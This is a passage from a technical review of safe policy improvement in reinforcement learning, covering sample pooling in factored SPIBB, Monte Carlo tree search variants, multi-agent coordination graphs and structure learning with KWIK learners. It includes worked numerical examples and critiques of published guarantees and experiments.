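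However, the baselines favour pooling and pruning. Engelen and colleagues built each one by taking the optimal policy and moving some of its probability to the other actions. A method can improve on such a baseline only by avoiding these mistaken actions, and Πb-SPIBB can reduce an action's probability only once that action is known. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the baseline takes each of the two mistaken actions 2.5 percent of the time, so a flat method with a threshold of 200 needs about 8,000 visits to a state before it can drop one of them. Pooling makes these rare actions known much sooner, and pruning can remove them entirely.

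Pruning had no effect in Gridworld because every move can end in any of the four directions, so an adversary choosing the outcomes could keep the agent away from the goal forever. The worst-case value is therefore zero in every cell, while the best-case value of every action is positive. Rock-Paper-Scissors has a similar problem, since any move can win or lose any round. Pruning needs environments where some actions guarantee a decent result and others cannot achieve one.

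The gain from pooling in Taxi is harder to explain. Its 300 parameters only describe where the taxi, the passenger and the destination are at the start, which doesn't affect how to drive. The definition of a class also treats equal constants as equal formulas, so pooling transitions with equal constants may account for the gain. In that case, pooling should also help in Pac-Man, provided some of its state-action pairs have equal constants, but Engelen and colleagues report that it changed nothing there.

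### One bad estimate in many places

In Taxi, Resource Gathering and Rock-Paper-Scissors, some seeds produced policies worse than the baseline, and the drops were more severe with pooling than without. Engelen and colleagues explain that when samples are pooled, a wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs at once.

Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how this happens. A game has 20 rounds, and the player gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The opponent tends to choose the move that beats the player's previous one. After the player plays rock, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4, and rock and scissors with probability 0.3 each. The best reply is scissors, which earns 0.1 per round on average, compared with 0 for paper and −0.1 for rock.

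After the opening round, all pairs with the same previous move belong to one class, whatever the round and whatever the player does next. A class gains about six samples per game and reaches the threshold of 200 after about 32 games. With 200 samples, and considering only the current round, a reply other than scissors looks best by chance about one time in six. When this happens, the algorithm gives that wrong reply after rock in every round.

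By contrast, a flat method with 200 samples of each reply in each of 60 states that follow a rock would choose wrongly in some of these states in almost every run, but rarely in most of them at once. Its performance would therefore vary little from run to run. If the 60 states share a single estimate based on 200 samples, their errors are perfectly correlated and no longer average out, so the choice is right in every state in about five runs out of six and wrong in every state in the rest.

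Pooling doesn't make estimates less accurate, because for any given log a pooled estimate uses at least as many samples as a flat one. By the time a flat method has 200 samples in each of 60 states, the pooled estimate has at least 12,000 and is almost never wrong. The danger comes just after a class reaches the threshold, when the pooled method changes its policy in hundreds of states at once while the flat method still copies the baseline nearly everywhere. Raising the threshold to 1,000 lowers the chance of a wrong reply from one in six to about one in a hundred. In the experiments, the higher threshold suppressed the bad seeds while keeping the savings in data.

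Pooling samples also casts doubt on reusing thresholds that worked for flat methods. The theorem allows for the case where the errors in all known pairs point in the wrong direction at once. This is extremely unlikely when each pair is estimated separately, which probably helps explain why flat methods work with thresholds far below the proved ones. When the pairs share a pooled estimate, one unlucky sample is enough to cause it.

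Engelen and colleagues write that parametric SPIBB is guaranteed to perform at least as well as standard SPIBB. If this refers to actual returns, their own results on the worst seeds contradict it. Pooling does produce at least as many known pairs, and merging identical experiments doesn't weaken the single-step error bound. But more known pairs only let the algorithm optimize more freely in the estimated model, which can produce a worse policy.

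They also point out that all the observed losses stayed within the admissible loss ζ. At these thresholds, ζ is so large that this was hardly in doubt. For δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 200, they calculate a ζ of about 41.36 in Rock-Paper-Scissors. A player's total over the 20 rounds is between −20 and 20, so no policy could lose more than 40 against the baseline. At a threshold of 1,000, ζ is about 19.09, but the guarantee concerns expected returns. Against this opponent, every policy has an expected return between about −2 and 2, so the largest possible loss is about 4. In Taxi, ζ is about 2,895.

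A useful guarantee for Rock-Paper-Scissors might be a loss of at most 0.5. Engelen and colleagues calculate ζ with a bound derived by Wienhöft and colleagues, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the threshold. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 would therefore take about 1.5 million samples per class, or 230,000 games. A flat method would need the same number of samples of each rare action in each state, or about 58 million visits to every state.

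## Can the method work when there are too many states to list?

Pooling samples reduces the data that safe policy improvement needs, but not the computation. Factored Πb-SPIBB goes through every joint state to find the known pairs, and again in each round of planning. For a ring of 35 on-off machines, a table with one value per joint state would take about 275 gigabytes, although the transition model has only about 10,000 components.

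Later algorithms avoid listing every state by planning only from the current state. They still copy the baseline exactly on bootstrapped pairs, but they only approximate the best choice among the known actions.

### Why planning stays expensive

Planning is harder than finding the known pairs. Checking whether a pair is known takes one counter lookup per variable, and an algorithm can do this whenever it needs the answer. But dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of all states that can follow it, so one round takes up to |S|²|A| steps, or about 23 trillion for 20 machines and 21 actions.

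This would take much less computation if the value function also split into small parts. It usually doesn't, because the variables influence one another over time, but Guestrin and colleagues point out that it may still be close to a sum of such parts. In an example from *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011), a ring of four computers that rarely fail, a sum with one term per computer is enough for a nearly optimal policy. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) shows that planning can take polynomial time when the value function is exactly linear in known features and the model's variables can be eliminated in an efficient order. But no method of this kind works for every factored MDP. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora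 and colleagues (2002) construct factored MDPs whose optimal policies and value functions have no compact representation in any standard parametric form.

SPIBB adds a difficulty because the value of a restricted policy also depends on which state-action pairs are bootstrapped and what the baseline does there, and neither has to follow the environment's structure.

The safety theorem bounds the loss of every policy in Πb, not only the best one. An approximate planner therefore keeps the guarantee as long as it copies the baseline on bootstrapped pairs. However, the bound subtracts the predicted improvement, which can be negative when the planner is approximate. The bound on the loss then grows by the same amount.

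### Planning from the current state

*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in an algorithm called MCTS-SPIBB. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state, picks an action, and starts again once the real system has moved to its next state.

The simulations build up a tree of states. For each action in each of these states, the search records how often it has tried the action and the average return that followed. It then prefers the action with the highest

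Q(s, a) + 2C · √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average return, N(s) and N(s, a) are numbers of simulated visits (not counts in the log), and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a state outside the tree, the search adds that state and finishes the simulation with a simple fixed policy.

MCTS-SPIBB runs these simulations in the estimated model but chooses actions differently. In the earlier example with four actions, a₁ and a₄ have too few samples, and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The search therefore takes a₁ in 10 percent of its visits to that state and a₄ in 20 percent. In the other 70 percent, it uses the formula to choose between the known actions a₂ and a₃. The constraint has to apply throughout the tree, because otherwise an action could look good only because of a later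 move that the new policy isn't allowed to make.

After the last simulation, the algorithm takes the average returns as estimated values, uses the usual SPIBB rule to set the action probabilities, and draws the real action from those probabilities.

The policy is therefore in Πb after any number of simulations, so this part of the SPIBB guarantee carries over exactly. The search may pick different known actions on different visits to the same state, but this only makes the policy more random and keeps it in Πb. The search is certain to choose the right known action only in the limit of infinitely many simulations. With the estimated values from the example, the baseline is worth 2.6. Giving the known actions' total probability of 0.7 to a₃ raises this to 3.0, but giving it to a₂ by mistake lowers it to 2.3, which is worse than the baseline even under the estimated model.

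A user could check for this by simulating both policies in the estimated model, but this is slow because the new policy requires a search at every step.

### How many simulations are enough?

Castellini and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the current state converges to the value of the best policy in Πb. With L bootstrapped and K known actions in every state and a tree of depth D, they bound the remaining bias after m simulations by a constant times

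(LᴰKD · log m + LᴰKᴰ) / m

The number of states does not appear in this bound, but the depth appears as an exponent. With four bootstrapped and four known actions and a depth of 15, LᴰKᴰ is about 10¹⁸. The search also cuts off each simulation once discounting makes later rewards negligible, which adds a small error.

The proof is less rigorous than the formula makes it appear. For a tree of depth 1, it bounds two bias terms by 1 and then drops them, although a bound of 1 does not shrink as m grows. This gap can be fixed because the payoffs at the leaves have a fixed distribution, which makes both terms zero. Other steps replace proportions after m simulations with their limits, so the result is best read as describing what happens as m grows large.

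Castellini and colleagues also calculated how many simulations their theory requires before the estimates reliably concentrate. They got about 5 · 10⁶³ for one state of a small grid and about 5 · 10⁶² for one state of a seven-machine network. They used at most 10,000 simulations in their experiments, and they attribute the difference to a very cautious assumption in the proof.

In those experiments, the gap between MCTS-SPIBB and exact SPIBB shrank towards zero as the number of simulations rose from 100 to 10,000. The experiments used grids of 9, 16 and 25 cells and a ring of seven machines, with 20 logs for each. The ring was an undemanding test because, on average, only 13.4 percent of the eight actions in a state were known. At least 46 percent of the states must therefore have had at most one known action, and in those states both algorithms return the baseline.

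### From 12 machines to 35

In the main experiment, Castellini and colleagues increased the number of machines while keeping the log at 5,000 trajectories and the threshold at 5. They used a laptop with 10 GB of memory and compared MCTS-SPIBB with two versions of SPIBB, one that solves the value equations exactly and one that uses dynamic programming.

| Machines | Joint states | Share of actions known | Exact SPIBB | Dynamic programming | MCTS-SPIBB |
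|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 98% | ran | ran | ran |
| 7 | 128 | 49% | ran | ran | ran |
| 10 | 1,024 | 18% | ran | ran | ran |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12% | failed | ran | ran |
| 13 | 8,192 | 8.5% | failed | failed | ran |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 6.1% | failed | failed | ran |
| 35 | 34 billion | 4% | failed | failed | ran |

With 4,000 simulations, MCTS-SPIBB took about 12 seconds per step and improved on the baseline at 13, 20 and 35 machines. At that rate, a run of 15 steps takes about three minutes. Twelve seconds per decision is fine for a plant that needs one decision an hour, but too slow for a moving vehicle. SPIBB computes the whole policy at once, whereas MCTS-SPIBB computes it one state at a time as the system runs, so nobody can inspect the complete policy before deployment.

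The improvement shrank as the network grew, which Castellini and colleagues attribute to the falling share of known actions. MCTS-SPIBB needs less computation but just as much data, because it is a flat method. The share of known actions in the table must refer to only some of the states, presumably those the system visits, because 5,000 trajectories could not cover 4 percent of the 1.2 trillion state-action pairs in the largest network.

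The source of the gains in the large networks is not entirely clear. The baseline there did nothing if all machines were running, restarted the nearest broken one if some were, and restarted a random one if none were. This rule is almost deterministic, and a flat SPIBB method cannot change a deterministic baseline. However, 4 percent of the 36 actions were known, or about 1.4 per state, so the baseline that produced the log probably varied its actions more than this rule would.

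Castellini and colleagues tested safety on the 25-cell grid and the seven-machine ring. MCTS-SPIBB performed almost identically to SPIBB and never fell below the baseline, on average or in the worst 15 percent of runs, whereas the unconstrained learner fell below it on the smallest logs. With 20 logs per setting, the worst 15 percent is only three runs. On the Wet Chicken river, with 10,000 runs per setting, MCTS-SPIBB also performed much like SPIBB. The other algorithms ran out of memory on rivers larger than 60 by 60 cells, while MCTS-SPIBB still improved on the baseline at 70 by 70. But that size has only 4,900 states, and a program that stores only the possible transitions should be able to handle it.

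### Listing only the states in the log

A flat method can also avoid the full list without tree search, because its estimated model gives positive probability only to next states in the log. A log of 5,000 trajectories with 15 steps each has at most 80,000 distinct states, whether the network has 20 machines or 35, and an algorithm can plan over those with ordinary dynamic programming.

In *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) add SDP-SPIBB, an algorithm based on this idea, and test it alongside MCTS-SPIBB on four benchmark problems. A shorter overview by Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli, *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, explains that SDP-SPIBB updates only pairs with nonzero estimated transition probabilities, so the computation it needs depends on the size of the log.

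The overview equates the state-action pairs that have nonzero estimates with the known pairs, but a pair has nonzero estimates as soon as it occurs once. The algorithm also needs values for the rarely observed pairs, because the new policy still takes them as often as the baseline does. If the algorithm includes them, it solves the same problem as SPIBB, and SPIBB's guarantee applies without any limit or approximation. The amount of computation still depends only on the log, because a log cannot contain more distinct pairs than transitions.

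This shortcut doesn't work with a factored model. Multiplying component estimates gives positive probability to joint states that never occurred in the log, and there can be too many of these to list, so a factored method needs sampling or some other approximation.

### When several agents act at once

Tree search can handle many states but not many actions, because it has to try every known action in a state before it can compare them. If a central controller decides at each step which of 32 machines to activate, it must choose among 2³², or about 4.3 billion, joint actions.

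*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) handles state spaces too large to list by factoring both the transition model and the value function. Its algorithm, FV-MCTS-SPIBB, pools samples by keeping counts for each component, and a component depends only on the actions of the agents that affect its variable. To simulate a step, the algorithm draws each variable's next value separately, so it never needs a table of joint states.

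For the value function, it uses a coordination graph, in which an edge connects two agents if the best action of one depends on what the other does. The value of a joint action a is then a sum over agents and edges:

Q(a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

With 32 machines in a ring and two actions per machine, the search estimates, for each state it visits, 64 values for single machines and 128 for pairs of neighbours, instead of 4.3 billion for joint actions.

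The best joint action is the one with the largest sum. Suppose three machines stand in a row, and only these pairwise values matter (each row gives the action of the lower-numbered machine first):

| Actions | Machines 1 and 2 | Machines 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | 4 | 1 |
| wait, restart | 5 | 3 |
| restart, wait | 6 | 7 |
| restart, restart | 2 | 4 |

Variable elimination removes one machine at a time. Machine 1 can contribute at most 6 if machine 2 waits and 5 if machine 2 restarts. Machine 3 can contribute at most 3 and 7 in the same two cases. The best total is therefore 6 + 3 = 9 if machine 2 waits and 5 + 7 = 12 if it restarts. So machine 2 should restart, and machines 1 and 3 should wait, since those are the choices that gave the 5 and the 7.

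Variable elimination always finds the best joint action, but removing a machine creates a table over all of its neighbours' joint actions, and this table grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

Max-Plus avoids these tables by having neighbours exchange messages. In the example, machine 1 sends the numbers 6 and 5 to machine 2, and machine 3 sends 3 and 7, so machine 2 reaches the same totals. The computation per round grows only linearly with the number of edges. Max-Plus finds the best joint action if the graph has no loops. In a ring, a message can travel back to its sender and influence it, so Max-Plus is not guaranteed to find the best joint action, although it usually does well in practice.

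### Keeping joint actions safe

SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probability for every bootstrapped joint action, and there may be billions of those. Bianchi and colleagues found a neat way to do this without listing them:

1. Draw a joint action from the baseline.
2. If it is bootstrapped, take it.
3. Otherwise discard it, and use Max-Plus or variable elimination to find the best known joint action.

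Each bootstrapped joint action keeps exactly its baseline probability, and the best of the known joint actions gets all the remaining probability. The algorithm does this both in the simulations and when it picks the real action.

The third step must not assemble a bootstrapped joint action, so each agent may use only local actions that are known in every combination with the other agents' actions. In the example, if restarting machine 2 fails this test, machine 2 has to wait, and the best remaining choice is to restart the other two, which has a value of 9.

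This test is strict when one variable depends on several agents' actions. Suppose two pumps are off, each has its own controller, and starting both at once may blow a fuse. The log contains many cases of starting either pump or neither, but none of starting both. "Start" then fails the test for both pumps, and the algorithm treats starting pump A alone as bootstrapped despite the many samples. This is hard to avoid, because a separate list of permitted actions for each pump cannot allow either pump to start alone without also allowing both to start at once. The strict test reduces the possible improvement but not safety, because the baseline remains one of the permitted policies.

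Taken literally, the published definition is even stricter. It checks all variables, so one poorly sampled local action of one agent would rule out every action of every other agent. The accompanying illustration suggests that the intended test covers only the variables an agent's own action affects.

As in MCTS-SPIBB, then, the constraint holds exactly after any number of simulations. Convergence to the best permitted policy now depends on more than the number of simulations:

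- Max-Plus or variable elimination has to find the best joint action, which Max-Plus guarantees only on graphs without loops.
- The exploration bonus has to work when the search calculates it separately for each agent. Bianchi and colleagues describe this as an open problem with encouraging empirical evidence.
- The value function has to split into the terms of the coordination graph, which is generally only approximately true.

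In a ring, even unlimited simulations might therefore not lead to the best permitted policy.

The gap in the factored safety proof also affects this algorithm. A known action may lead to a joint state that never occurred in the log, and with this many joint states, it often will.

### Thirty-two machines and sixteen drones

In the multi-agent version of SysAdmin, each machine has nine possible conditions and its own agent, which either activates it or does nothing. With 32 machines, there are about 10³⁰ joint states. Bianchi and colleagues could run ordinary SPIBB, the exact method, only when there were three machines. FV-MCTS-SPIBB performed about as well in that case, which is the only direct comparison of the two.

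With eight machines in a ring, FV-MCTS-SPIBB with Max-Plus averaged a return of 22.3, compared with 13.4 for MCTS-SPIBB and about 12 for the baseline. It used 100 simulations per decision, while MCTS-SPIBB used 1,000. At 24 and 32 machines, it was the only method that still improved on the baseline.

Bianchi and colleagues attribute the gap at eight machines to better use of the data rather than better search. The later overview supports this by repeating the comparison with 10,000 simulations for MCTS-SPIBB and adding SDP-SPIBB, which uses dynamic programming instead of simulations. Both flat methods score around 15, against about 22 for the factored one. Since dynamic programming does no better than tree search here, the flat methods probably lack data rather than computing time.

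Variable elimination became too slow at 16 machines, which Bianchi and colleagues attribute to its exponential running time. That is surprising for a ring. Removing a machine joins its two neighbours and leaves a smaller ring, so each step involves at most three machines, or eight combinations of actions. If the coordination graph was the ring itself, the implementation is a more likely cause.

Another experiment used 16 machines arranged in a star and compared the algorithm with the same search without the safety constraint. The baseline's average return was 21.2.

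| Trajectories in the log | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| 10,000 | 38.9 | 37.1 |

The constraint prevented a loss with five trajectories and cost a little with 10,000, the same pattern as in the single-agent experiments.

The second problem is a delivery task in which drones fly to assigned regions and lose points for collisions. Each drone has ten actions, and the coordination graph changes as the drones move. The average return rose from 457.7 to 655.6 with eight drones and from 454.2 to 748.1 with 16 drones, which have 10¹⁶ joint actions.

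The evidence on safety is weaker for the drones. With eight drones and a log of 50 trajectories, Bianchi and colleagues report a return of 412.1 for the constrained method and describe it as similar to the baseline. If the baseline also scored 457.7 here, that is a 10 percent drop, which may be noise. They also planned with γ = 1, and the theorem's bound on the loss divides by 1 − γ, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

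For both problems, the experiments seem to have used a single log of each size and repeated only the runs of the resulting policy. The worst 15 percent of those runs show how the policy does when chance events in the environment go badly. The failure probability δ concerns the chance of drawing an unrepresentative log, so measuring it would take many logs of the same size.

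## Can the structure be learned from the same data?

The factored algorithms described so far take the parents of every variable as input. In a system with many variables, an expert may not be able to list all the parents correctly. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) proposes an algorithm that learns the parents from the same log it uses to estimate the probabilities. The user only has to supply an upper limit on how many parents a variable can have.

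In a simulated stock market, this algorithm needed about four times as much data as one given the correct parents, but only a fiftieth as much as the flat method. In Taxi, it did slightly worse than the flat method.

### Learners that can answer "I do not know"

SPIBB has to separate reliable estimates from unreliable ones. Counting samples is enough when each variable's parents are known, but not when they are unknown, because the samples may mix several distributions. Suppose a machine fails 5 percent of the time when its neighbour is running and 35 percent when the neighbour is down. If the neighbour runs 80 percent of the time, an algorithm that ignores the neighbour will, with enough data, settle on a very precise estimate of 11 percent, which is wrong in both cases.

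Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a type of learner that suits this problem. A KWIK learner receives a series of inputs (here, states) and for each one either makes a prediction or answers "I do not know". After an "I do not know", it observes an outcome that it can learn from. It must meet two requirements:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, all of its predictions are within ε of the truth.
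- The number of "I do not know" answers stays below a fixed bound, which should grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The simplest noisy example is a biased coin. The learner answers "I do not know" for the first log(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses, then predicts the observed frequency of heads. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs 185 tosses before it can predict. The count thresholds in SPIBB work the same way, with a separate coin or die for each state-action pair or transition component.

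Both requirements must hold even if an adversary picks the inputs. This is useful when learning from a log, because the baseline determines which states occur and how often. But the first requirement assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true one. Li and colleagues note that the predictions may be inaccurate if they don't.

The second requirement is less useful offline, and only the first matters for safety. In online learning, an algorithm such as R-max can respond to "I do not know" by visiting the state it lacks data on. An offline log is fixed, so if it lacks the necessary samples, the answer never changes and SPIBB keeps copying the baseline in that state.

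### One learner per variable and action

The algorithm is called Structure Learning Πb-SPIBB:

1. For every variable and action, create a KWIK learner with accuracy ε/|X| and failure probability δ/(|X||A|). Give it all logged transitions with that action.
2. For every state-action pair, query the learners for that action, one per variable.
3. If any of them answers "I do not know", put the pair in the bootstrapped set and set the estimated probability of every next state to zero.
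4. Otherwise, multiply the predicted distributions to get the distribution over joint next states.
5. Return the policy in Πb with the highest value in this estimated model.

A SysAdmin ring of nine machines has ten actions, so the algorithm creates 90 learners and queries them on 5,120 state-action pairs. Any KWIK learner will work. If the learners receive the correct parents as input and only count samples, the algorithm is the same as Factored Πb-SPIBB except for the zeros in step 3.

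Simão and Spaan tried two learners, SL and k-meteorologists, that search for each variable's parents. Both require an upper bound d on the in-degree and treat every set of exactly d variables as a candidate. With nine machines and d = 3, there are 84 candidates, each with 2³ = 8 settings. If a variable has only one or two parents, any candidate that includes them still gives the right distribution but divides the samples more finely than necessary.

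The number of candidates grows quickly with d. For 20 machines, it is 1,140 with d = 3 and 15,504 with d = 5.

### SL: testing whether other variables matter

*Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) introduced the SL learner for online learning in one long trial without resets. The learner uses the fact that, given the values of a variable's true parents, the distribution of that variable's next value doesn't depend on any other variable.

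In a given state s, SL accepts a candidate if it passes two tests:

- Combine the candidate with each of the other candidates in turn. For every combination, the log must contain at least m samples that match s on all the variables in the combination.
- The distributions estimated from these groups of samples must all be within an L1 distance of ε₁ of one another.

If a candidate passes, SL returns one of these estimates. If none passes, it answers "I do not know".

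The SysAdmin failure probabilities in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) show how this works. A running machine fails with probability 0.05 if both neighbours are running, and each broken neighbour adds 0.3. In the nine-machine ring, the true parents of machine 1 are machines 9, 1 and 2. The candidate parent set {1, 2, 3} leaves out machine 9. Suppose machine 9 is running in 80 percent of the samples, regardless of the other machines.

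If machine 9 is down and the others are running, combining {1, 2, 3} with {4, 5, 6} gives an estimated failure probability of 0.11, because the samples mix both conditions of machine 9. Combining {1, 2, 3} with {1, 2, 9} gives 0.35. The L1 distance is 0.48, so the candidate fails with ε₁ = 0.2. If all machines are running, the two estimates are 0.11 and 0.05 and the distance is 0.12, so the candidate can pass even though a parent is missing.

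The prediction is still reliable. One of the other candidates contains all the true parents, so the estimate from that combination is correct up to sampling error. All the other estimates are within ε₁ of it, so whichever one SL returns is off by at most ε₁ plus the sampling error. This argument requires d to be large enough that some candidate contains all the true parents.

The drawback is that this takes more data. Two candidates with no machine in common cover six machines, which have 64 settings. With even coverage, collecting m samples of each setting takes eight times as many transitions as it does for one candidate's eight settings. Each learner also has to track 11,424 different distributions, compared with 672 for the candidates alone. If 2d is at least the number of variables, some pairs of candidates cover the whole state, and SL then needs m samples of every joint state, as a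 flat method does.

### k-meteorologists: scoring predictions

Diuk and colleagues avoid these combinations by scoring each candidate parent set on its own predictions. They compare the problem to moving to a town with k radio and TV stations and wanting to know whose weather forecast to trust. Each morning you write down every station's predicted chance of rain, and each evening you write down whether it rained. Each candidate parent set corresponds to one station.

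If outcomes were certain, a single wrong prediction would rule out a candidate. With random outcomes, the method has to add up squared errors instead. Let z be 1 if the machine fails and 0 if it doesn't. A candidate that predicts a failure probability of q gets a squared error of (q − z)². If the true probability is p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q = p.

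In the example with only machine 9 down, the correct candidate predicts 0.35 and has an expected error of 0.228. The candidate that leaves out machine 9 predicts 0.11 and has an expected error of 0.285. But the machine keeps running 65 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the wrong candidate has the smaller error. After ten comparisons, the wrong candidate still has the lower total error about 26 percent of the time. After 100, that falls below 1 percent.

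The learner therefore counts how often each pair of candidates disagrees. After c disagreements, which Simão and Spaan call mismatches, it drops the candidate with the larger total error. For a queried state, it returns the average prediction of the remaining candidates if each has at least m samples of its own setting and all their predictions are within ε₁ of one another. Otherwise it returns "I do not know".

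Diuk and colleagues prove that the number of "I do not know" answers needed to find the right candidate grows in proportion to k · log(k/δ)/ε², where k is the number of candidates. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The corresponding bound for SL has k² in place of k, which is 7,056 instead of 84 in the nine-machine ring. These are worst-case bounds for online learning, so they don't directly determine how much logged data an offline method needs. A single logged transition can count as a mismatch for hundreds of pairs of candidates.

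Diuk and colleagues describe the method for variables with two values. For variables with more than two, Simão and Spaan define the squared error as (1 − P̂(x))², where x is the value that occurred. This is the same as Diuk and colleagues' score when there are two values, but it can favour the wrong candidate when there are more.

Suppose a variable with five values always keeps its current value when a certain switch is off. When the switch is on, the variable keeps its value with probability 0.8 and changes to each of the other four with probability 0.05. If the switch is on half the time, a candidate that includes it has an average squared error of 0.106. A candidate that leaves it out predicts 0.9 and 0.025 and has an average squared error of 0.104, so with enough data the learner would drop the correct candidate. Adding up the squared errors for all five values, instead of using only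 the one that occurred, would fix this. The problem doesn't affect the on-off machines in SysAdmin, but it could affect Taxi, whose variables have four or five values.

### What the theorem requires

Simão and Spaan prove that their algorithm has the same guarantee as Factored Πb-SPIBB, with the same formula for ζ. Each of the |X||A| learners has a failure probability of at most δ/(|X||A|), and if none of them fails, Strehl's lemma limits the joint error of every known state-action pair to ε. The rest of the argument is taken from the flat proof, so the earlier problem of known actions that lead to unfamiliar states remains.

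The theorem holds for any learner that is "KWIK-admissible", meaning it meets both KWIK requirements. SL and k-meteorologists meet them only if no variable has more than d parents. The conference paper leaves this condition out of the theorem, but Simão adds it in his thesis. The user therefore still has to know something about the structure, although a limit on the number of parents is usually much easier to supply than a full list of them.

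Choosing d too large is safe but inefficient. In the nine-machine ring, raising d from 3 to 4 increases the number of settings per candidate from 8 to 16, and the number for the largest combinations in SL from 64 to 256. With d = 5, the largest combinations cover all 512 joint states.

The guarantee also requires far more accuracy than a realistic log can provide. With γ = 0.99, it is meaningful only if ε is below 0.005, so each of the nine components must have an error below about 0.00056. The formula of Diuk and colleagues then requires on the order of 40 million mismatches before a candidate can be dropped. Simão and Spaan used 300 to 2,000 in their experiments.

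### Unknown pairs that end the episode

Step 3 of the algorithm causes a separate problem for the guarantee. Simão and Spaan describe bootstrapped pairs as absorbing, which usually means the system stays in the same state forever and keeps collecting rewards. But these pairs have no next state, so in the estimated model the episode ends after the reward for that action.

The guaranteed loss ζ depends on the estimated model's returns for the new policy and the baseline, and ending episodes early can badly distort both. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per step and takes a bootstrapped action on one step in five. With γ = 0.99, its true return is 100, but its estimated return is only 4.8, because episodes in the estimated model last five steps on average.

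As in the pump example, this is cautious if all rewards are positive, but not if they are costs. Suppose a vehicle pays 1 per step until it arrives, and the baseline chooses between two roads with equal probability:

| | Main road | Side road | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to arrive | 20 | 60 | 20 or 60 |
| True return | −18.2 | −45.3 | −31.7 |
| Estimated return | −18.2 | −2.0 | −10.1 |

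Every state on the main road has plenty of samples. The side road passes through so many states that none has enough, so in the estimated model the trip ends after the first bootstrapped action. The algorithm therefore always takes the side road. The predicted improvement is 8.1, so for a very small ε the theorem guarantees a gain of about 8, but the policy actually loses 13.5.

The flat algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it keeps its rough estimates for bootstrapped pairs. Each may rest on only one or two samples, but together they show that the side road takes about 60 steps. Structure Learning Πb-SPIBB could similarly use the estimates of the best remaining candidate, although this would need a new proof. It could instead assume the worst possible return after every bootstrapped pair and compare the result with the baseline's average return in the log. This would be safe as long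 as the estimates for the known pairs are accurate, but it would reject many good policies.

### Experiments on three problems

Simão and Spaan tested both learners on Taxi, a SysAdmin ring of nine machines and the simulated stock market, known as Stock-Trading. They ran 50 repetitions for each log size and compared the results with flat Πb-SPIBB and with Factored Πb-SPIBB, which had the correct parents as input. For each method and problem, they chose parameters that kept the method safe while reducing the data it needed:

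| Method | Parameters | Taxi | SysAdmin | Stock-Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | m | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Known structure | m | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| SL | m, ε₁ | 20, 0.01 | 10, 0.20 | 20, 0.30 |
| k-meteorologists | m, ε₁, c | 10, 0.01, 2,000 | 10, 0.00, 2,000 | 20, 0.01, 300 |

(The 0.00 is presumably a rounded value, since no two predictions can be less than zero apart.)

In Stock-Trading, the algorithm with k-meteorologists needed 200 trajectories to find the optimal policy, compared with about 50 when the structure was known and 10,000 for the flat method. The flat method had a lower count threshold than the other two, so threshold tuning does not explain its disadvantage.

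Simão and Spaan describe the relative performance in SysAdmin as similar, but the parameters matter more there. If the log covers all states and actions evenly, a threshold of 10 with known parents takes 800 transitions, or 20 trajectories. The k-meteorologists learner needs 2,000 mismatches before it can drop a candidate, which takes at least 20,000 transitions over the ten actions, or 500 trajectories. The flat threshold of 100 takes 12,800 trajectories, but a flat threshold of 10 would take 1,280, about two and a half times as many as k-meteorologists.

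SL has a low threshold in SysAdmin too, but in practice its second test requires many more samples. When one neighbour is down, the failure probability is 0.35, and an estimate from 10 samples has a standard error of about 0.15. The test requires dozens of such estimates to be within 0.1 of one another (an L1 distance of 0.2), which typically takes a few hundred samples per setting.

### Why learning the structure didn't help in Taxi

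In Taxi, both versions with structure learning were slightly more conservative than the flat method. Simão and Spaan don't find this surprising, because a DBN suits Taxi poorly.

The search also requires data. For any d of two or more, SL needs m samples of the complete joint state because its combinations cover all four variables. With m = 20, this is twice as many samples as the flat method needs.

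The problem with the k-meteorologists learner is instead that it needs 2,000 mismatches before it can drop a candidate, and until then all the candidates have to agree. At 50 trajectories, where the flat method already improves on the baseline, the log has at most about 1,700 transitions per action if all actions are equally common, which is too few to drop any candidate. SL needed fewer trajectories than k-meteorologists to improve on the baseline, which Simão and Spaan also attribute to the large number of mismatches k-meteorologists needs.

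### How well the learners found the parents

Simão and Spaan also counted how many true parents the learners missed. For SL, they used the number missing from the chosen candidate, and for k-meteorologists, the average number missing from the remaining candidates. They summed both over all variables and actions.

In the nine-machine ring, this number starts high. A random set of three machines misses two of a machine's three parents on average. If a restart always works, a restarted machine has no parents, which leaves 81 combinations of machine and action with three parents each. Before k-meteorologists drops any candidates, it therefore misses 162 of 243 parents on average.

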